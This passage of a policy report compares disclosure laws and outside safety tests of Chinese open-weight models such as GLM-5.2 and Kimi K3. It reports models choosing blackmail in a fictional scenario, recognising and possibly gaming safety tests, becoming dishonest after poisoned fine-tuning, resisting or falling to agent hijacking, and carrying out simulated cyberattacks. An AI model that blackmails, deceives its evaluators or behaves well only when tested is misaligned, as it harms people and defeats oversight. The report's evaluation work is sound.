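Virkkunen also said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Z.ai did roughly the opposite when it warned about GLM-5.3 and then released it. If regulators treated such a warning mainly as grounds for punishment, developers would learn not to give one.

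None of the nine Chinese developers is publicly known to have appointed a representative under Article 54 or notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk. Companies do not have to announce either step, so some may have complied. No American state is known to have acted against a Chinese developer under the state laws. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, and California's probably doesn't cover any of the models in the table.

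### Do disclosure laws burden only domestic companies?

Critics of disclosure laws can argue that American developers must pay for compliance and tell competitors about their weaknesses, while Chinese developers release similar models and publish nothing. This is largely true of the state laws in practice. Their compute threshold covers the largest American developers but not the Chinese ones, and a state would struggle to collect a penalty from a company in China. Even in the EU, the two companies that Bloomberg's sources expect to face formal proceedings are American.

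But the laws do not distinguish by nationality. An American company that trains smaller models is also exempt, and a Chinese company that trained a large enough model would have to produce the same documents. Chinese developers must also satisfy a regulator at home. The EU's lower threshold probably covers K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, so it applies more evenly to developers in the two countries.

The burden on American companies is also fairly small, since the leading ones were already publishing most of these documents voluntarily. Repealing the laws would save these companies a little money but would not make any Chinese developer publish more.

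The unequal coverage is a better reason to change who the laws cover. A state could let its regulator designate models by capability, as the Commission can. It could also require large American cloud companies to obtain and publish a risk assessment before they host a highly capable model, wherever its developer is based. Those companies have assets in the United States and are much easier to sue than a laboratory in Beijing. People could still download the weights and run them on their own machines, but a developer that wanted access to the biggest American hosts would have a commercial reason to publish.

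## What do outside tests find in Chinese models?

Outside testers have found that the best Chinese open-weight models can carry out much of a simulated cyberattack on their own, though less reliably than the best American models. They have also found that the Chinese models' safeguards do little to prevent this. There is less evidence on biological weapons and loss of control. Outside tests provide some of the results that developers don't publish, but most of these tests come out after the model is available for anyone to download.

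### The American test of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, tests Chinese models and publishes the results. In July 2026 it reported on GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model that prompted Z.ai's warning. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's cooperation. Z.ai had reported no results on cyber capability or safeguards for this model.

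The centre used two cyber benchmarks. ExploitBench, which Z.ai later used for GLM-5.3, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a full attack. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hardest puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

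CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and probably better than any other open-weight model at the time.

In these capability tests, the American models ran without their system-level safeguards (the filters that a company puts around a model). This shows the most a model can do, but the public gets the American models with the filters on. The table is therefore a poor guide to how much each model could help a criminal. GLM-5.2 might be more useful to an attacker than a more capable American model that blocks the request.

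The centre tested safeguards separately, this time with the American models' filters on. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that required developing an exploit. The centre also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, but the American models resisted attacks tailored to each model for longer.

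GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. The centre did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 could help someone grow a pathogen.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI combines its benchmarks into a single score with a method that psychologists developed for human examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

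P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. On the centre's charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. Digital Today reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 200 points more than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That gap multiplies the odds by about 3.2, so V4 Pro would solve roughly 76% of the tasks that K2.5 has an even chance of solving.

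Plotting these scores against release dates gives an estimate of how many months a model lags behind. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months on reasoning. The two estimates cover different skills, so both could be right, but without the outside test readers would have had only DeepSeek's more flattering one. Neither is a good measure of danger, because general ability includes skills such as school mathematics.

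### The American and British test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's cyber skills, and they published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The most capable models achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while K3 achieved it on none.

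The 24% for GLM-5.2 is higher than the 21.4% in the American centre's earlier report. The difference is almost three times that report's standard error, so it is more likely due to a change in the test setup than to chance. Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 later gave nearly the same figures as the joint assessment, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for K3. If Z.ai measured them independently, they support the two foreign governments' results.

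The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the attacker first scouts the network, then steals passwords and moves between machines, and finally steals data. The later steps are harder, so a model that reaches step 16 has done much less than half the work.

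| Model | Average step reached (of 32) | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | — |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

One success in ten attempts proves that K3 can complete the attack, but is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had a deliberate way through, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also gave K3 its initial access. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gets it into the network and tells it to attack.

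K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations during the tests. As with GLM-5.2, the American models in the comparison ran with their system-level safeguards off. The assessment does not cover biology or loss of control, and because of how K3 was hosted, the testers could run only some of their cyber tests. They based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

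### Independent researchers

Private researchers have studied some of the subjects that governments left out. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation, so Yong, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) carried out their own. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* examined the model's refusals of weapons-related requests and its cyber capability.

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3, the next major Kimi model, two weeks after Moonshot published its weights. K3 correctly answered 88.9% of 1,273 questions on WMDP-Bio, the test used on Heron in the first section. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 86.7% and OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 85.0%. As with Heron, a score this high means a harder test is needed, and Moonshot has not published one for K3.

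The audit also shows that results can depend heavily on who hosts an open-weight model. Agarwal ran K3 on Moonshot's service, with the company's filter and the model's reasoning on, and then on another company's servers without either. In a fictional scenario that gave K3 a chance to blackmail someone, it did so in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% on the other servers. An assessment of Moonshot's service would therefore poorly describe the copies that other people run.

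Agarwal changed both the filter and the reasoning at once, so it is unclear which made the difference. The result also comes from a single scenario, and K3 did no harm in two others. In the same test, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose blackmail in 98% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. These figures come from one author and need confirmation before anyone relies on them.

### Tests by Chinese institutes

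The Shanghai AI Laboratory has run the broadest published tests, using the yellow and red lines in its own framework. Its first report, in July 2025, covered eighteen models, eight of them from Alibaba and DeepSeek. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or autonomous AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, and most models crossed it for persuasion. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line, and said it needed more detailed work to decide.

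The second report did not settle that question. In February 2026 Liu and colleagues tested thirteen models, including eight from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai, but updated only five of the seven areas, leaving out biology and chemistry. The models solved easy and moderately difficult hacking puzzles but consistently failed those that required long planning, and they recovered badly from mistakes. Five months later K3 completed the 32-step network attack. The tests were different, but a reassuring cyber result can evidently become outdated within months.

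The February report also found that further training could make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects if 1% to 5% of the training examples were bad. Someone who adapts an open-weight model could cause this by accident, and the original developer's tests would not detect it.

Concordia AI repeats its tests to track changes over time. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began in 2025 with models from fifteen developers worldwide, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, and covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 and then reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key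 threshold. The findings cover models from many countries, so they don't show how much of the increase came from Chinese ones.

CAICT focused on models that write software. In July 2025 it graded fifteen open models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek.

| CAICT's grade | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

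AI Safety in China reports that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models resisted only 53.7% of testers' requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

These results, from an institute under the Chinese industry ministry, are some of the most worrying published on Chinese models. But because CAICT anonymised most of them, a bank that uses a Qwen model cannot find out whether that model is one of the two high-risk ones. ChinAI notes that CAICT also reported a 200% increase in harmful output under attack for "a domestic reasoning large model" without naming it. CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July 2026 and said it would issue certificates and publicise results.

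### Do Chinese and foreign testers agree?

Outside tests mostly agree on how the models are changing and that their safeguards are weak. Concordia AI and the American and British institutes all found that newer models were much better at cyberattack. CAICT and CAISI both found that Chinese models often help with work an attacker needs. Neither Chinese nor Western testers have shown that Chinese models are safe in biology.

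It is harder to tell whether Chinese and foreign testers would give the same model the same grade, because the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT tested earlier versions of GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek than the foreign governments did, and used different tests.

The clearest disagreement is between two Chinese institutes. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory placed every model it tested below its yellow line for cyberattack, while CAICT rated two coding models high-risk. Both findings could be right, because CAICT measured whether a beginner could get harmful code from a model, and the laboratory measured whether a model could carry out an attack itself.

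CAICT found that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI are exceptions, and their work is much closer to what American developers report in system cards.

### Most results come after release

| Test | Results published | Were the weights already public? |
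|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, first report | July 2025 | Yes, for all eight Chinese models |
| CAICT, coding models | July 2025 | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, second report | February 2026 | Yes, for the six open-weight Chinese models |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Yes, for a month |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | No, they followed four days later |
| Anzen Research (Agarwal), Kimi K3 | 10 August 2026 | Yes, for two weeks |

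An outside test that comes after a model's release, like a developer's own late result, cannot affect the decision to release it. The K3 assessment is the exception because Moonshot sold access to the model before it published the weights. But neither government had the power to delay their release, and Moonshot published them on schedule.

Outside tests can also lag behind new releases. By November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranked Chinese model on one general index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The government results are for its predecessor, and the published figures on K3.1 Pro's hacking ability come from its developer, Moonshot.

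### What outsiders cannot see

A developer knows what it trained a model on, how earlier versions behaved, what went wrong when its own staff used the model and why it decided to release it. If Heron's developer published only the weights, outside researchers could train away the model's refusals, recruit volunteers and eventually discover that it helps beginners in the laboratory. But they would not learn that the company had seen the same result months earlier and released Heron anyway.

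Outsiders could test Chinese models more thoroughly than they have. Anyone with enough computing power could train GLM-5.2 to be as dangerous as possible and then test it, as OpenAI did with its own open-weight model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with the model's built-in safeguards in place, and describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### The testers' interests

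Governments that test a rival country's models have an interest in the outcome. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "malicious" extraction of capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). CAISI is part of the same government, which might like Chinese models to look inferior and unsafe.

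Its GLM-5.2 report doesn't read like propaganda. The centre praised the model's resistance to hijacking, explained its settings in detail and reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark scores to check it was running the model properly. ExploitBench is public, so others can check that result. But the cyber and biological refusal tests are private, which keeps the questions out of future training data but also means Z.ai cannot repeat the tests and dispute the results.

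Chinese testers have interests too. CAICT works under a ministry that promotes the industry, and the Shanghai laboratory trains its own models. Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote a guide to managing the risks of open-weight models in November 2026, so Concordia now works with a company that an independent monitor of Chinese AI would have to judge. Agreement between testers with opposing interests, as on weak cyber safeguards, is therefore stronger evidence than any single report.

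### Models that recognise tests

Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, put models into fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, and measured how often they recognised that they were being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM-5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at nearly 80%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the rates for Chinese models had been close to zero a few months earlier.

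Measured rates of test recognition depend heavily on the method. Agarwal found that V4 Pro recognised a test in only 1% of runs. Recognising a test also doesn't prove that a model is changing its behaviour because of it. When run outside Moonshot's service, K3 recognised the blackmail scenario as a test in 91% of runs and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of them.

The problem affects some results more than others. A model cannot fake breaking into a network, so K3's cyber scores are a minimum estimate of its ability. Good behaviour is easier to fake, which makes tests for loss of control the least reliable. The same doubt applies to American models. Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but UK AISI warned that it could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they recognised the test.

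### The advantage of open weights

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model much more thoroughly than a closed one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by Concordia AI and Z.ai (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), points out that with open weights, researchers can check a developer's claims, attack the model with the same tools a real attacker would use, and study its internal workings. Studying the internal workings may eventually help show whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed it is being tested.

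Outsiders can do little of this with a closed American model without the company's permission. CAISI could get unfiltered versions of Claude and GPT, but an ordinary researcher cannot. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access after the audit's biological test questions went through its service, although the audit was meant to measure danger. The public therefore depends more on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents than on Z.ai's.

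But few people can afford to run their own tests on open weights. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs expensive hardware, and a good biological test needs specialists as well. Tse and colleagues also argue that developers should be cautious at smaller signs of danger before they release weights, because they lose control of the model afterwards.

Outside tests have been a fair substitute for developers' disclosures about cyberattack. At the time, the public learned more about GLM-5.2's hacking ability from CAISI than from Z.ai. Outside tests are a poor substitute in biology, where they have mostly measured refusals and exam knowledge, and they cannot replace a framework that commits a company before it knows the results. Developers could make outside tests much more useful by giving testers access and waiting for their findings before publishing the weights. Moonshot released K3's weights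 eleven days after launching the model, which was long enough for two governments to publish a cyber assessment but probably too short for a laboratory trial with volunteers.
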